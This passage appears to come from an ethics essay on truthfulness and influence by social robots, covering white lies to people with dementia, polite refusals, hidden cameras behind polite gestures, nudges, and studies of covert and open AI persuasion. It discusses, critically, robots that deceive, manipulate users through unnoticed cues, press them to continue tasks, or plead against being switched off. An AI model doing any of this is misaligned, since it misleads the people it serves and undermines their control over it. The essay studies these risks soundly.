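Kirtley and Williamson describe a similar reply. When Nora wonders whether John is still at work, a carer answers that this makes sense, since it's only half past two, and that he's a hard worker. They call this "going along with" her and do not count it as lying, because the carer did not introduce the idea. But the reply gives Nora a new reason to think John is at work, so it deceives her at least a little.

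The robot could instead respond to the feeling behind the question: "You're missing John. How did you two meet?" Nora still believes he is alive, but the robot has not added to that belief. She also learns that it has registered what is troubling her. The Alzheimer's Society suggests similar wording, such as "You must be lonely without your husband?" Kirtley and Williamson would ask about John partly to find out whether Nora wants him in particular or something she associates with him, such as a hug or a talk about the children over dinner. Her carers may be able to give her some of that.

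Small changes in wording can make such a reply misleading. "What does John like for his tea?" implies that he is alive. By saying "I miss him too", the robot claims a feeling it probably does not have.

Nora may not accept the change of subject. If she asks again when John is coming, "not today" is true but suggests that he will come another day. "I don't know the answer to that at the moment", one of the openings the Alzheimer's Society offers, is false if the robot has her records. The robot would do better to fetch someone at this point. In one of Kirtley and Williamson's versions, staff tactfully tell Nora the whole truth. They take her to her room, go through photographs of John's life with her, tell her about his beautiful funeral and stay while she grieves. She is also somewhat relieved, because she can stop searching for him. A robot could find the photographs, but a person should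 probably do the rest.

Research on hospital staff gives this approach some support. *I want to get out … I've got a child at home* (Pilnick, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) analysed 54 interactions between staff and patients with dementia on four wards. When patients said something that did not match the facts, staff challenged it, changed the subject, found some part of it they could share, or joined in with it. In Aged Care Insite's *Two of the best ways to respond to people with dementia*, Alison Pilnick says that challenging patients could make their distress worse, and that joining in worked only for a while, because the promised visitor never came. She recommends changing the subject or finding a part to share, for instance by asking a patient who is waiting for his dead father, "Do you miss your dad?" But another of her examples is telling someone who is worried about a child or pet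 left alone that a neighbour is looking after everything, which is a lie unless a neighbour really is.

There is also evidence on the other side. In *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (Murray, Thompson and colleagues, 2024), the lead researcher worked as a nurse on two dementia wards for 338 hours and recorded 250 untruths by 63 staff. Some worked well. A patient who was calling for their mother seemed satisfied when a healthcare assistant said confidently that she was at home and fine. Others failed, as when an irritated nurse claimed that a patient's daughter had rung to insist she take her painkillers, and the patient later spat them out. Murray and colleagues found that patients' reactions to such blatant lies depended on the speaker's motive and manner, not on the lie's content.

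If that is right, the warmth may be soothing even without the falsehood, but the study did not compare warm lies with warm truths. It also leaves open whether a robot could supply the warmth. A robot does have the time that hurried staff lack, and it can ask Nora about her wedding as patiently at the ninth question as at the first.

### The bad poem

The friend with the bad poem is not confused, so the only difficulty is tact. A friend who recognises "You must have put a lot of work into it" as an evasion can infer that the poem is bad, much as the reader of Grice's reference letter infers that the candidate is weak. But a delighted smile makes the remark sound like praise. A robot's gestures could have the same effect, as when Shim and Arkin's robot acted happy about wrong answers.

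To tell tact from deception, it is useful to ask whether the speaker needs the friend to take the remark as praise. A tactful speaker doesn't mind if the friend works out what the remark meant, and will say more if asked. If the friend then asks whether to pay for 500 printed copies, another remark about hard work would no longer be tactful, because the friend is about to lose money over a false belief.

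Hints are riskier for robots than for people, because a hint works only if the hearer expects the speaker to hint. Someone who thinks machines are literal-minded may take a robot's hint at face value. A softened opinion, such as "The last verse is much stronger than the first," is kind, and it is safer because it leaves less to guesswork.

People seem to like softened opinions when children give them. *We give kids mixed messages about lying* (Reynolds, 2023) reports a study in which 438 adults watched videos of children commenting on things like a sibling's terrible musical performance. The children called it the best they had ever heard, "pretty good", "not great" or terrible. Where a lie would have been polite, adults judged the children who told the subtle truth most favourably. They preferred polite liars to blunt truth-tellers, but trusted the liars less. This gives some support to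 the middle position, but the adults were judging other people's conversations, and the sibling might have preferred the lie.

### Refusing politely

A robot also disappoints people when it refuses a request. Politeness theory suggests that it must trade clarity against courtesy, but *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) found that one reply did well on both. In the experiment, 31 people from a university community, with an average age of about 24, each played a member of a team building an electrical circuit. While their teammate Sam was out of the room, they made four improper requests to a Furhat, a robot in the form of a talking head. They asked it to reveal Sam's payment code, take five minutes off the team's recorded time, agree that Sam was unqualified, and prank Sam by pretending not to recognise him.

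The robot had one reply for each of Brown and Levinson's strategies. Every participant heard all 16 combinations of request and reply and rated each on scales from 1 to 7.

| Strategy | The robot's reply | Harshness | Effectiveness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | Calls the request wrong and unacceptable | 4.95 | 5.32 | 5.11 |
| Positive politeness | Calls the person "friend" and asks if they want to get the team into trouble | 3.27 | 4.12 | 4.62 |
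| Negative politeness | Apologises and says the team doesn't ask such things | 2.19 | 5.00 | 5.85 |
| Off record | Is surprised, and remarks "What a thing to say" | 2.93 | 3.65 | 4.62 |

Participants found the formal apology the most polite and the most appropriate reply, and thought it nearly as likely to work as the blunt one. They thought the hint was the least likely to work. Mott and colleagues recommend that robots choose between the two direct styles, using the blunt one for requests that could cost someone money and the formal one for social offences such as insulting Sam. They call this "bounded proportionality".

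The study is small and tested only one wording of each strategy. The friendly reply was rather passive-aggressive, so its low scores may reflect that wording more than friendliness in general. Participants also judged what would be effective in an imaginary situation, and the study did not measure whether a refusal changed what people did. Even so, the result makes it less likely that a robot has to be vague to be polite. Critics of fake feeling might still object to the robot's "I am sorry", though in a formal refusal most people probably hear it as a courtesy rather than a report of sorrow.

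An earlier experiment suggests that robots can also be too harsh. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 58 people watched videos of a humanoid robot, Pepper, teaching two players a board game. When one player left, the other asked Pepper either for a hint or to check whether the absent player's wallet contained money. Pepper either asked whether the player should really be requesting that or said outright that it was wrong. Viewers thought the gentle question was too mild for the wallet request and the rebuke much too harsh for the hint request. Only the rebuke over the hint clearly made them like the robot less, so a robot that is unsure how serious a request is should probably choose the gentler response.

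But a robot still has to refuse improper requests. Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that a robot can influence people for the worse if it merely asks for clarification of such a request. They also warn against robots that deceive people by seeming to agree and then never doing what they were asked.

### A voice that fits the robot

A robot that chooses its words carefully can still mislead people through its looks and voice. If it asks Nora about John in the voice of an experienced bereavement counsellor, she may think it understands grief. Huang and Moore (2022), in *Is honesty the best policy for mismatched partners?*, argue that how a robot looks and sounds should match what it can do.

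The case for truthful and tactful robots starts from the idea that conversation is easiest between partners with similar knowledge, communication skills and memory. Parents and babies are mismatched, as are people and animals, but they get along because the mismatch is obvious. A robot's human face and fluent voice hide the mismatch, so people don't know how simply to speak or when to give up.

Huang and Moore propose that designers use "honest signals". In biology, these are signals that an animal cannot fake, so others can rely on them. Their example of good design is MiRo, an animal-like robot with a voice matched to its body and behaviour. People who meet it have little reason to expect a conversation. Huang and Moore add that signals need to be right only on average, since a robot's parts rarely develop at the same pace.

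The comparison with biology is imperfect because a company can give a robot any voice it likes, so the robot's signals are honest only as long as the company wants them to be. Huang and Moore also note that people attribute minds even to moving triangles. They use this to argue that humanlike features are unnecessary, but it equally suggests that honest features won't stop people from imagining that a robot feels something. Their paper is an opinion piece that proposes an untested hypothesis. It is more convincing about a robot's abilities than about its feelings, because a simpler voice could warn Nora that the robot won't follow a complicated story, but nobody knows what kind of voice would tell her that it has no feelings.

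The right match between a robot's voice and its abilities also changes as robots improve. Language models can now follow a complicated story, so a fluent voice exaggerates a robot's conversational skill less than it did in 2022. The voice may still exaggerate what the robot can see and remember, or what it can do if Nora falls.

### When silence misleads

*Grief, Trauma and Mistaken Identity* lists omission and distraction as techniques of "ethical deception". By that standard, a robot that asks Nora how she met John is deceiving her, because it doesn't correct her mistake and moves the conversation on. The disagreement is partly about what "deception" means. If it means causing a false belief, the robot hasn't deceived Nora, because she already had the false belief.

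But silence can also cause false beliefs when people expect to be told something. If Carla normally announces every message as it arrives, Karen will take Carla's silence to mean that her results haven't come. *Honesty and Its Limits* suggests being as honest in such cases as the other person is entitled to expect. Karen is surely entitled to know that her own results have come. Jack has a much weaker claim to a full description of a stranger's gesture.

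Carla could withhold the details openly by saying that the results are in and offering to ring the doctor. Karen might guess from this that the news is bad. The designers can largely prevent that by having Carla refer every result, good or bad, to the doctor, and by telling Karen about this policy in advance. People find such policies hard to keep because a nurse with good news wants to share it, but a robot can follow one without exception.

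### When no truth is kind

"Is John dead?" is harder to answer than "When will he be home?" The robot can say yes gently or fetch somebody, but it can't choose a more comfortable truth, so anyone who holds the middle position has to accept that truthfulness sometimes hurts.

It is less clear whether a robot should ever lie to prevent the hurt. Kirtley and Williamson advise carers to start as close to the whole truth as possible and to lie only in extreme circumstances, to avoid physical or psychological harm. In their example, Nora is shouting at another resident, whom she accuses of hiding John. A carer tells her that John is still at work, that nobody has hidden him and that he just isn't here. The last two statements are true and might have been enough on their own. If they weren't, and Nora was about to hit someone, a lie could well be the lesser evil. A robot that could never lie would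 have to call for help, which might not come in time.

People with memory problems do not seem to want an absolute rule against lying. In *To Lie or Not to Lie*, Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020) held focus groups in Ireland with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone rejected lying with the intention to deceive, but they thought a "good lie" or "white lie" was acceptable in certain circumstances. This supports a strong presumption of truthfulness with rare exceptions, though it does not show that people would accept the same lies from a robot as from a daughter or a nurse.

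Some unwelcome truths are easier to accept if people discover them for themselves. In *Navigating dementia care*, a study of family carers in Lima, one carer's mother wanted to go out and buy fish at seven in the evening. The carer went with her to the stall. The mother saw it was closed and said that was fine, and they walked home.

### Different ideas of bluntness

A remark that sounds refreshingly frank in one country may sound brutal in another. Indurkhya concludes that there may be no universal answer, and that designers should study small groups of users and build solutions for each culture. His example is *The Farewell*, a 2019 film in which a Chinese family hides a grandmother's lung cancer from her and stages a wedding so that everyone can see her one last time. A granddaughter who lives in the United States objects. The film draws on the life of its director, Lulu Wang, whose grandmother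 was given three months to live in 2013 and was still doing well when the film came out.

Much of the variation is in how to say things, and a truthful robot can adapt to that. It could tell one user that a verse doesn't work and ask another whether the verse might be even better if it were shorter. It would also have to learn how people in each place understand its hints, because "you must have put a lot of work into it" may be understood as criticism in one place and as a compliment in another.

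The family in *The Farewell* disagrees about whether a patient should hear the diagnosis at all, and a softer phrase doesn't settle that. The patient's nationality doesn't settle it either, since plenty of people in any country would rather not know, while others would be furious to learn that their relatives had known for months. A robot could ask its owner, while she is well, whether she would want to know. If Karen has said that she doesn't want to hear bad news about her health, Carla can remind her of that when the results arrive and ask whether she has changed her mind.

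## Hidden abilities and influence that users do not notice

A robot could be truthful and tactful in everything it said and still keep something from its owner. Suppose the widower's robot always tells him correctly whether his daughter has phoned. When he undresses for bed, it turns its face to the wall, as a polite guest might. But a camera on the side of its head, which he doesn't know about, keeps filming him.

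### The robot that looks away

Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017) described a robot much like this one in *Averting Robot Eyes*. They expect home robots to harm privacy, but think the robots can also be useful if consumers trust them, so they look for technical ways to limit the harm. According to *Block that metaphor* (2018), a commentary on the debate, they also proposed a principle of "honest anthropomorphism" to protect people who let a robot into their home, even one as simple as a vacuum cleaner. Roughly, this means that a robot's humanlike features should be a reliable guide to what it is doing. For example, a robot should not look away while it is still filming.

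Leong and Selinger (2019), in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, took up the opposite idea, "dishonest anthropomorphism", and classified the ways humanlike features can mislead people and the harms that may follow. In Danaher's summary, such features make people automatically treat a machine as humanlike and expect it to behave as a human would. The widower knows that a guest who faces the wall can't see him. But a robot may have cameras anywhere on its body, or see in infra-red, so the same assumption could leave him exposed. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from humans.

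A robot can gather a lot of information while behaving politely. According to a legal article on Mondaq, a humanoid whose sensors are always on can collect voice recordings and continuous video of every room it enters. *Block that metaphor* adds that Asimov's stories mislead people about this because they present robots as independent beings. A household robot is more like an extension of its manufacturer into the home, and the commentary invites readers to imagine one made by Facebook.

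Danaher's question about whose motives a robot's signals serve is useful for the same reason. The widower might be glad for his daughter to see the footage in case he falls. He might accept the manufacturer using it to improve the robot's navigation, but he would probably object if an insurer bought it. The robot turns its face to the wall the same way in all three cases, so he can't tell by watching it whose motives the gesture serves.

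### Whether a robot can betray anyone

Most people disapprove of a robot that films in secret, but it is harder to say what makes it worse than a phone that tracks its owner. Danaher first considers Isaac and Bridewell's rule, under which a good enough motive can justify deception. The rule would condemn a company that spies on customers for marketing purposes, and might excuse a government trying to prevent a terrorist attack. He thinks social robots need a stricter rule, and takes the basis for it from the philosopher Avishai Margalit's work on betrayal:

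1. Some human relations are "thin", like a purchase, and their duties come mostly from a contract. Others are "thick", like friendship and family, and depend on shared memories, shared meaning and a sense of belonging.
2. People in thick relations owe each other loyalty, which other considerations do not easily override. Someone betrays a thick relation by giving the other person good reason to reconsider what it meant.
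3. Companies sell some robots as companions, and these robots share people's daily lives, react to them and help them, so relations with them can become thick.
4. Therefore a companion robot that hides an ability and uses it against its user's interests betrays that user.

A robot that makes coffee in a café has only a slight relationship with its customers. Secretly filming them would wrong them, but it would not betray a friendship.

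Margalit suggests at one point that only humans can have thick relations. Danaher replies with his ethical behaviourism, which holds that a robot that consistently behaves like a friend can be one. He acknowledges the irony that if all relations with robots are fake, as critics of simulated feeling believe, the hidden camera betrays no real bond. The people who most distrust robot companions would then find it hardest to explain why secret filming by one is especially bad.

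The critics can reject this. A man who marries a woman for her savings and never loves her has still betrayed her, because he invited her trust and used it against her. A company that sells a "companion" also invites its customers' trust, whether or not the machine can be anyone's friend. On this view, the company betrays its customers and the robot is its instrument. This also fits the rule from the 2010 retreat that people, not robots, are responsible for what robots do.

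Both versions are difficult to apply because users differ in how attached they are to their robots. Someone who regards the robot as a gadget may feel that the camera invades his privacy without feeling betrayed. If the wrong depends on attachment, a manufacturer would owe more to a lonely customer than to a sociable one, and no outsider could tell how much more. Danaher mentions that the law could instead require robots' makers to be loyal to users, as it already requires lawyers and trustees to be loyal to the people they serve, with no friendship involved. He notes that such duties now cover only a few professions, and he does not want to rule out real friendship with robots. But a duty that applies whatever the customer feels seems much easier for a regulator to enforce.

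Loyalty can also require deception. The widower might fall, get up unhurt and ask the robot not to tell his daughter. Danaher expects people to want their robots to deceive outsiders on their behalf, as a father might cover for a son who has vandalised something. If the daughter also uses the robot, it may owe loyalty to both of them, as a person with two friends does. Danaher denies that the manufacturer can claim the same loyalty, because it does not take part in the shared life that creates the bond.

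Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, object that Danaher worries too little about robots that fake an ability. People who overestimate what a robot can see may trust it too much, whereas Danaher, as Berzuk and colleagues read him, thinks they will at worst be too cautious. If the widower thinks the robot's painted eyes can see him, he may count on it to call for help when he falls.

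### Telling kinds of influence apart

A robot with no hidden camera can still influence its owner without his noticing. Two tests help to classify a robot's influence. The first is whether the person can notice the influence and its aim. Berzuk and colleagues take this test from a framework by the design researcher Nynke Tromp and others, in which influence is hidden when a product prompts a decision that people think they made on their own. The second is whether the influence gives the person reasons. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) uses this test to distinguish persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that process by deceiving them.

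Suppose the robot's task is to get the widower to take a walk.

| Kind of influence | Can he notice it? | Does it give reasons? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open argument | Yes | Yes | Reminds him that his doctor recommended walking, and that rain is due after lunch |
| Open emotional appeal | Yes | Hardly any | Tells him it would be so happy if he went |
| Nudge | Often only in part | No | Puts him down for the eleven o'clock walking group, which he can cancel with a word |
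| Cue below awareness | No | No | Makes its voice very slightly flatter whenever he talks of staying in |

An influence can be open without giving reasons, such as when the robot whimpers while its owner tries to cancel a subscription. Covert argument gives reasons but hides their purpose, so it passes the test of reasons and fails the test of openness. For example, the robot could mention true advantages of its premium service whenever the widower talked about his health, as part of a sales campaign he knew nothing about. He could check these reasons, but he might have listened differently if he had known why the robot was giving them.

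Users have the least protection against cues they don't consciously notice, because they can neither assess them nor decide to ignore them. European law already forbids some subliminal techniques, but an inspector would find it hard to detect a robot that influences users with a flatter voice, because no single sentence would sound unusual.

### Influence without a false statement

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that an artificial agent can change someone's decision without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to disclose. It can also sound confident, warm and sympathetic without being competent, which may encourage people to rely on it more than they should.

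Some of this is still deception. If the robot lists three local taxi firms and leaves out the cheapest because the others pay its manufacturer, its list is true but misleading, because the widower will probably conclude that he has heard all the options. But the robot can also influence him without deceiving him. Suppose it learns that he says yes more often after he has been laughing, and so asks about renewing his subscription only on cheerful evenings. He knows what it is asking, how much the subscription costs and who gets the money. He believes nothing false, and the robot has broken no ordinary expectation about when someone may ask a question.

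A robot's physical abilities and appearance can also influence people. Berzuk and colleagues describe a robot that can hand someone an object but cannot take it back, so the person is stuck with it. They also imagine a sales robot that reads a customer's face with high-speed cameras, searches their social media and adjusts its pitch as they react. A human salesperson also watches customers, but on a much smaller scale. MIT's Boxie robot got people to give away a great deal of personal information because it was "adorable and unthreatening".

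It seems better to accept that a ban on deception leaves much unnoticed influence untouched than to count every unannounced purpose as deception. That broader definition would include a shop that plays slow music so that customers stay longer, and the word would no longer distinguish lying from ordinary sales techniques. The fourth principle covers deceptive design and illusions of feeling, and the question on a cheerful evening involves neither. Anyone who wants to forbid that question needs to argue from autonomy, as the HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy* page, a guide for people who design robots, does. It defines manipulation as influence that is not fully transparent or does not fully fit with the user's own deliberation, and gives the example of a robot that promotes its manufacturer's interests.

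### Robots that nudge people to be fairer

Nudges are a hard case because many people approve of them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, count something as a nudge only if it leaves every option open. A familiar example is a cash machine that returns the card before paying out, so that fewer people forget their card.

In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin ask whether companion robots should nudge their owners to treat other people better. A robot might smile when a child shares a toy and look disappointed when the child refuses. It might tap a parent who is absorbed in work when a child has been sitting alone in front of the television. It might also check its owner's calendar and suggest volunteering for an adult literacy campaign in her free time. They use John Rawls's theory of justice to define what is fair, though they say designers could choose another theory.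 Rawls's theory accepts inequalities only if they benefit everyone, especially the least advantaged.

These nudges are harder to defend than the walking group, because they mainly benefit somebody else. The usual defence of paternalism is that the person would want the result if they thought about it clearly. But the parent may not want it, and Borenstein and Arkin accept that she might take the tap as a remark about her parenting. They describe three levels of control that designers could give her:

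- With opt in, the robot nudges her only in ways she has selected.
- With opt out, it nudges her until she changes the settings.
- With no way out, she can't switch the nudges off at all, much as drivers can't remove the speed limiters fitted to some cars.

They do not choose between these three designs. Opt in is the easiest to justify, because a woman who asks for reminders about charity has chosen the influence herself. Opt out would reach more people, since most people keep whatever setting they start with, but the designers would then be using one nudge to get people to accept others. The "no way out" design does without the user's consent, and would need a much stronger reason than making her more generous.

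The toy example involves children, who cannot meaningfully opt in. Borenstein and Arkin chose sharing because research suggests that a dislike of inequality develops between the ages of 3 and 8, together with favouritism towards a child's own group. Parents already teach children to share, and could reasonably ask a robot to help. The robot's disappointed face would still imply a feeling it probably doesn't have. The robot could instead tell the child that it is the other child's turn.

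Gestures and other subtle cues may influence people more than a lecture does. Borenstein and Arkin present this as a hypothesis that Arkin's group was testing. If it is right, designers who want results will prefer the nudges users are least likely to notice.

### Nudges that come with a disclosure

Calboli's *Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?* examines how much of a nudge people can detect. A cooling-off period after a purchase is obvious and encourages people to think. The fake fly in an airport urinal works on an automatic habit, since men aim at it, but they can see the fly and guess its purpose. The effect of a default is much harder to notice. More people get vaccinated when a clinic books them an appointment they have to cancel than when they have to book it themselves. They can see the appointment and may even guess its purpose, but they can hardly tell how much the default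 influences them.

Governments usually give everyone the same nudge, or vary it between large groups. A robot that recognises faces could use a different one for each person. Calboli imagines a robot trainer that tells an older man how hard other people his age are training, and tells a teenager about other teenagers. A robot can also rearrange a person's surroundings, such as by moving healthy food to the front of the pantry. Calboli is mainly interested in how a robot could also adjust its disclosures, telling one user about every nudge and another about none.

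Calboli asks whether users should be allowed to choose hidden nudges, and gives the example of an obese person who believes that any disclosure would stop the nudges from working and asks for complete secrecy that they can never revoke. Calboli compares this to John Stuart Mill's problem of whether people may sell themselves into slavery, and leaves the question open. A sensible compromise would be for the person to know that the robot was nudging them to eat less, but not when or how, and to be able to end the arrangement at any time.

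A robot could also learn which mixture of nudges and disclosures changes its user's behaviour most. Calboli warns that people who feel watched may react against the robot to reassert their freedom. More seriously, the robot might learn to time its disclosures so that they weakened its nudges least, perhaps by making them late in the evening when the user was too tired to care. To prevent this, designers could decide in advance what the robot must disclose and when, and let it learn only which nudges to use.

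### Why telling people may not be enough

Berzuk and colleagues, who include computer scientists and legal scholars, doubt that disclosure solves the problem. They start from informed consent, the standard that doctors and researchers must meet before they treat or study someone. Their argument is roughly:

1. A person gives informed consent only if they understand what they are agreeing to and the decision is really their own.
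2. Social robots set off responses that may be partly biological. Even babies follow a robot's gaze, and adults respond to a robot as a social partner although they know it is a machine.
3. These responses distort people's understanding of the robot, and a designer can use them to influence their decisions.
4. Therefore accurate information does not by itself give people informed consent.

Damiano and Dumouchel's defence of lifelike robots also gives a reason for concern about them. If an emotional cue affects people without a false belief, correcting their beliefs won't stop the effect.

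Berzuk and colleagues also question contract law's assumption that people who deal face to face can judge whom they are dealing with. Courts are less willing to rescue such people from mistakes, but a customer can look straight at a robot without learning what it records. Berzuk and colleagues prefer the law on bars as a model. Canadian courts have required bars to take steps to keep customers safe, because bars profit from selling drinks that weaken customers' judgement. The researchers suggest that companies which profit by getting people to lower their guard should bear similar responsibility. They add that a design can make someone vulnerable who was not vulnerable before, which helps clarify the word "vulnerable", left undefined in the fourth principle.

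Their most striking evidence is a 2016 experiment by Denise Geiskkovitch and colleagues, in which a robot asked people to do a series of dull tasks. The participants knew they could stop at any time, but when they tried to, the robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Many thought the robot was broken or mistaken. This is good evidence that people don't always use a right they know they have. It is weaker evidence about social instincts, because some participants said they obeyed because they thought the robot could not respond to anything new, and people also give up on unresponsive machines that aren't social, such as ticket machines. The pressure was also open, since everyone could hear the robot telling them to go on.

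Another study they cite is closer to unnoticed influence. A robot asked passers-by for help, and people helped it for nearly 30% longer when its script matched their cultural background. Someone who heard only one version could not tell that the robot had chosen it to suit them.

The argument is too broad if it applies to all social robots. People cry at films they know are fictional, but they can still consent to watching them. An automatic response doesn't have to control a decision, especially when the person has time to think. Berzuk and colleagues want designers to keep a robot's apparent abilities close to its real ones, particularly where the difference affects a user's decision. They do not propose banning social robots, but they say it is essential not to compromise people's decisions about whether to interact with one in the first place. This limit is useful because it separates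 a robot that coaxes the widower into a walk, which affects one morning, from one that pleads with him when he reaches for the off switch, which interferes with the choice on which his consent to everything else depends.

When the user is a child, influence may be the robot's purpose. Berzuk and colleagues discuss a small study in which a boy with autism spent about 15 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. He showed fewer behaviours associated with autism than he did in class, and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. His parents could agree to the sessions, but he probably could not understand what the robot recorded or how it was trying to change him. Someone therefore has to monitor how much the robot changes his behaviour.

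### How well robots persuade

Robots can already influence people fairly well through open appeals. In *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess*, Saunderson and Nejat had 200 people play a jelly-bean guessing game while two robots competed to influence their estimates. The robots tried ten strategies, and the emotional and logical ones showed the most promise. The result for emotion is more surprising, because a robot's happiness has no bearing on the number of jelly beans. But the study was exploratory, and participants risked nothing by changing their guesses, so they might be harder to influence when their savings are at stake.

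In a later experiment, described in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had the robot Pepper try to influence people during attention and memory tasks. They varied whether Pepper acted as a peer or an authority, and whether it controlled monetary rewards or penalties. They concluded that robots should behave as peers who offer positive incentives. Cosmos' *beware the robot bearing gifts* reports that people were more comfortable with the friendly Pepper and more persuaded by it, while some called the authoritative version "creepy". Even so, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, most people in the authority group were following the robot's hints by the end.

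The HRI Value Compass describes a similar result for a robot that keeps people company while they drink alone. People followed its suggestions more often when it was engaging than when it was trying to moderate their drinking. Berzuk and colleagues add that people can be more willing to comply with a physically present robot than with a character on a screen. So a friendly robot in the living room, which is what companion-robot companies sell, is probably among the more persuasive designs. That helps when the robot is reminding someone to take their pills. Saunderson told Cosmos that the public knows little about how persuasive robots can be, although banks and restaurants can use them where money is at stake.

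Experiments with chatbots are much larger and show how persuasive open argument can be. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, mainly because they could supply more information faster. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

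An argument made openly can still mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model could raise their belief as well as lower it. People it talked into the theory rated the model as more informative than did people it talked out of the theory. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies. Openness therefore protects people best when the model is also required to be accurate.

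### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared covert and open persuasion by chatbots in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited registered voters from three American states and gave them a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the first group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

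The eight-week covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, and the covert campaign shifted it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

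One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had heard anything about it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, but 40% of the group still never heard the argument. But that can't be the whole explanation. Even if the entire shift came from the 60% who heard it, their opinions moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot also made its point only in passing, at most once in a relevant conversation, which is not very persuasive.

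In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it favourably to some of them. Those participants' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and much of the effect remained three weeks later. This suggests that secrecy itself was not the obstacle, and that a slanted assistant can change people's minds when they are focused on the subject.

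The experiment is somewhat reassuring about robots. It suggests that a company would change owners' politics very little in two months by having its companion robot slip remarks into everyday conversation. To have more effect, the robot would have to argue at length, and its owner would be much more likely to notice.

The experiment is less reassuring about subscription renewals, which a robot's manufacturer is more likely to want than a change in the widower's opinions about economics. He faces that decision every month, whether or not he mentions it, and his robot could raise the subject itself, since robots like ElliQ start conversations. The chatbot used only words, so the result does not cover gaze, touch, tone of voice or choosing a cheerful evening to ask. The study also did not cover children, people with dementia or anyone who had lived with a machine for years. The passers-by who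 gave a robot nearly 30% more of their time are closer to the widower's situation, but they were doing a stranger a small favour, and nobody asked them for money.

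## Whether lifelike robots mislead people, and what follows

Sharkey and Sharkey think that lifelike robots can give people harmful false beliefs, while Sorell and Draper see no deception in a robot seal that comforts people who know what it is. Part of this dispute is factual, because researchers can try to find out what users believe about their robots and whether those beliefs help or harm them.

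A false belief can occur alongside a benefit or a harm without causing either. Suppose a woman with dementia believes a robot cat is alive and becomes calmer. The belief may have calmed her, but so may the cat's soft fur or the nurse who sat with her to introduce it. If she later gets up to fetch the cat some milk and falls, the belief is a more obvious cause, because she probably would not have fetched milk for a cat she knew was a robot.

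### What people with dementia believe

*Social Robots for People with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten years of research on how people with dementia respond to robots. It covers 26 studies, selected from 991 search results, in which 558 people with dementia met 21 different robots. The studies lasted from a single session to nine months.

The table pairs the kinds of design cue they found with reactions from the studies. These pairings are only hypotheses, because the studies cannot establish which cue caused which reaction.

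| Kind of cue | Examples | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a living body | Breathing, a heartbeat, blinking | One person called an unresponsive robot dog dead; others thought a switched-off robot might be sick |
| Signs of social intention | Playful movement, gaze, nodding | A man decided that Paro liked him after it cooed and looked at him |
| Likeness to a familiar being | A cat's fur and purr, childlike gestures, a female voice | People asked about feeding a robot cat, letting it out and emptying its litter box |
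| Signs of a machine | Mechanical movement, plush texture | People remarked that a robot was like a toy, or noticed its batteries |

People can notice signs that a robot is a machine and still believe it is alive. One person felt the hard parts of a robot cat and concluded that it must be injured.

Most of these reactions are weak evidence of a false belief. People without dementia also talk to robots and feel sorry for them, and Wang and colleagues stress that these responses don't prove that anyone is mistaken. One person pitied a robot cat for its two broken legs, then added, "Good job it's not real!" Another took books from a shelf and discussed literature with Telenoid, a humanlike robot, as though teaching a student. But somebody was operating Telenoid remotely, so this participant was right to think there was a person to talk to.

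Other cases are much harder to explain as play. A woman with severe dementia kept touching the crotch of Hiro, a crying baby robot, and tried to undress it. Staff thought she was checking its nappy. Another participant thought Hiro was crying from hunger and said, with concern, that she could not breastfeed him.

Many people seem to waver between seeing a robot pet as a machine and seeing it as a real animal. One participant saw a robot cat as a machine on some days and as a real cat on others, depending partly on its purring and breathing. Care staff in another study said most residents understood that their robot pets were not real animals, but often changed their minds when the pets moved. A hospital patient asked Paro whether it was a friendly little seal and told it he loved it, but he also pointed out its batteries while scratching its tummy.

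The review by Wang and colleagues gives good evidence that some people with dementia hold false beliefs about robots, at least for a while, but it cannot show how common this is. Wang and colleagues do not count how many people took a robot for a living being, how many wavered and how many knew throughout that it was a machine. The studies they reviewed mostly report what staff and researchers noticed, and articles are more likely to mention an attempt to change a robot's nappy than an afternoon when somebody ignored the robot.

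Several of the studies suggest that such beliefs are more likely in the later stages of dementia, for which there is also the least evidence. Fourteen studies reported the severity of participants' dementia in a form that the reviewers could combine. These studies included 164 people, of whom 93 had mild dementia and only 22 had severe dementia.

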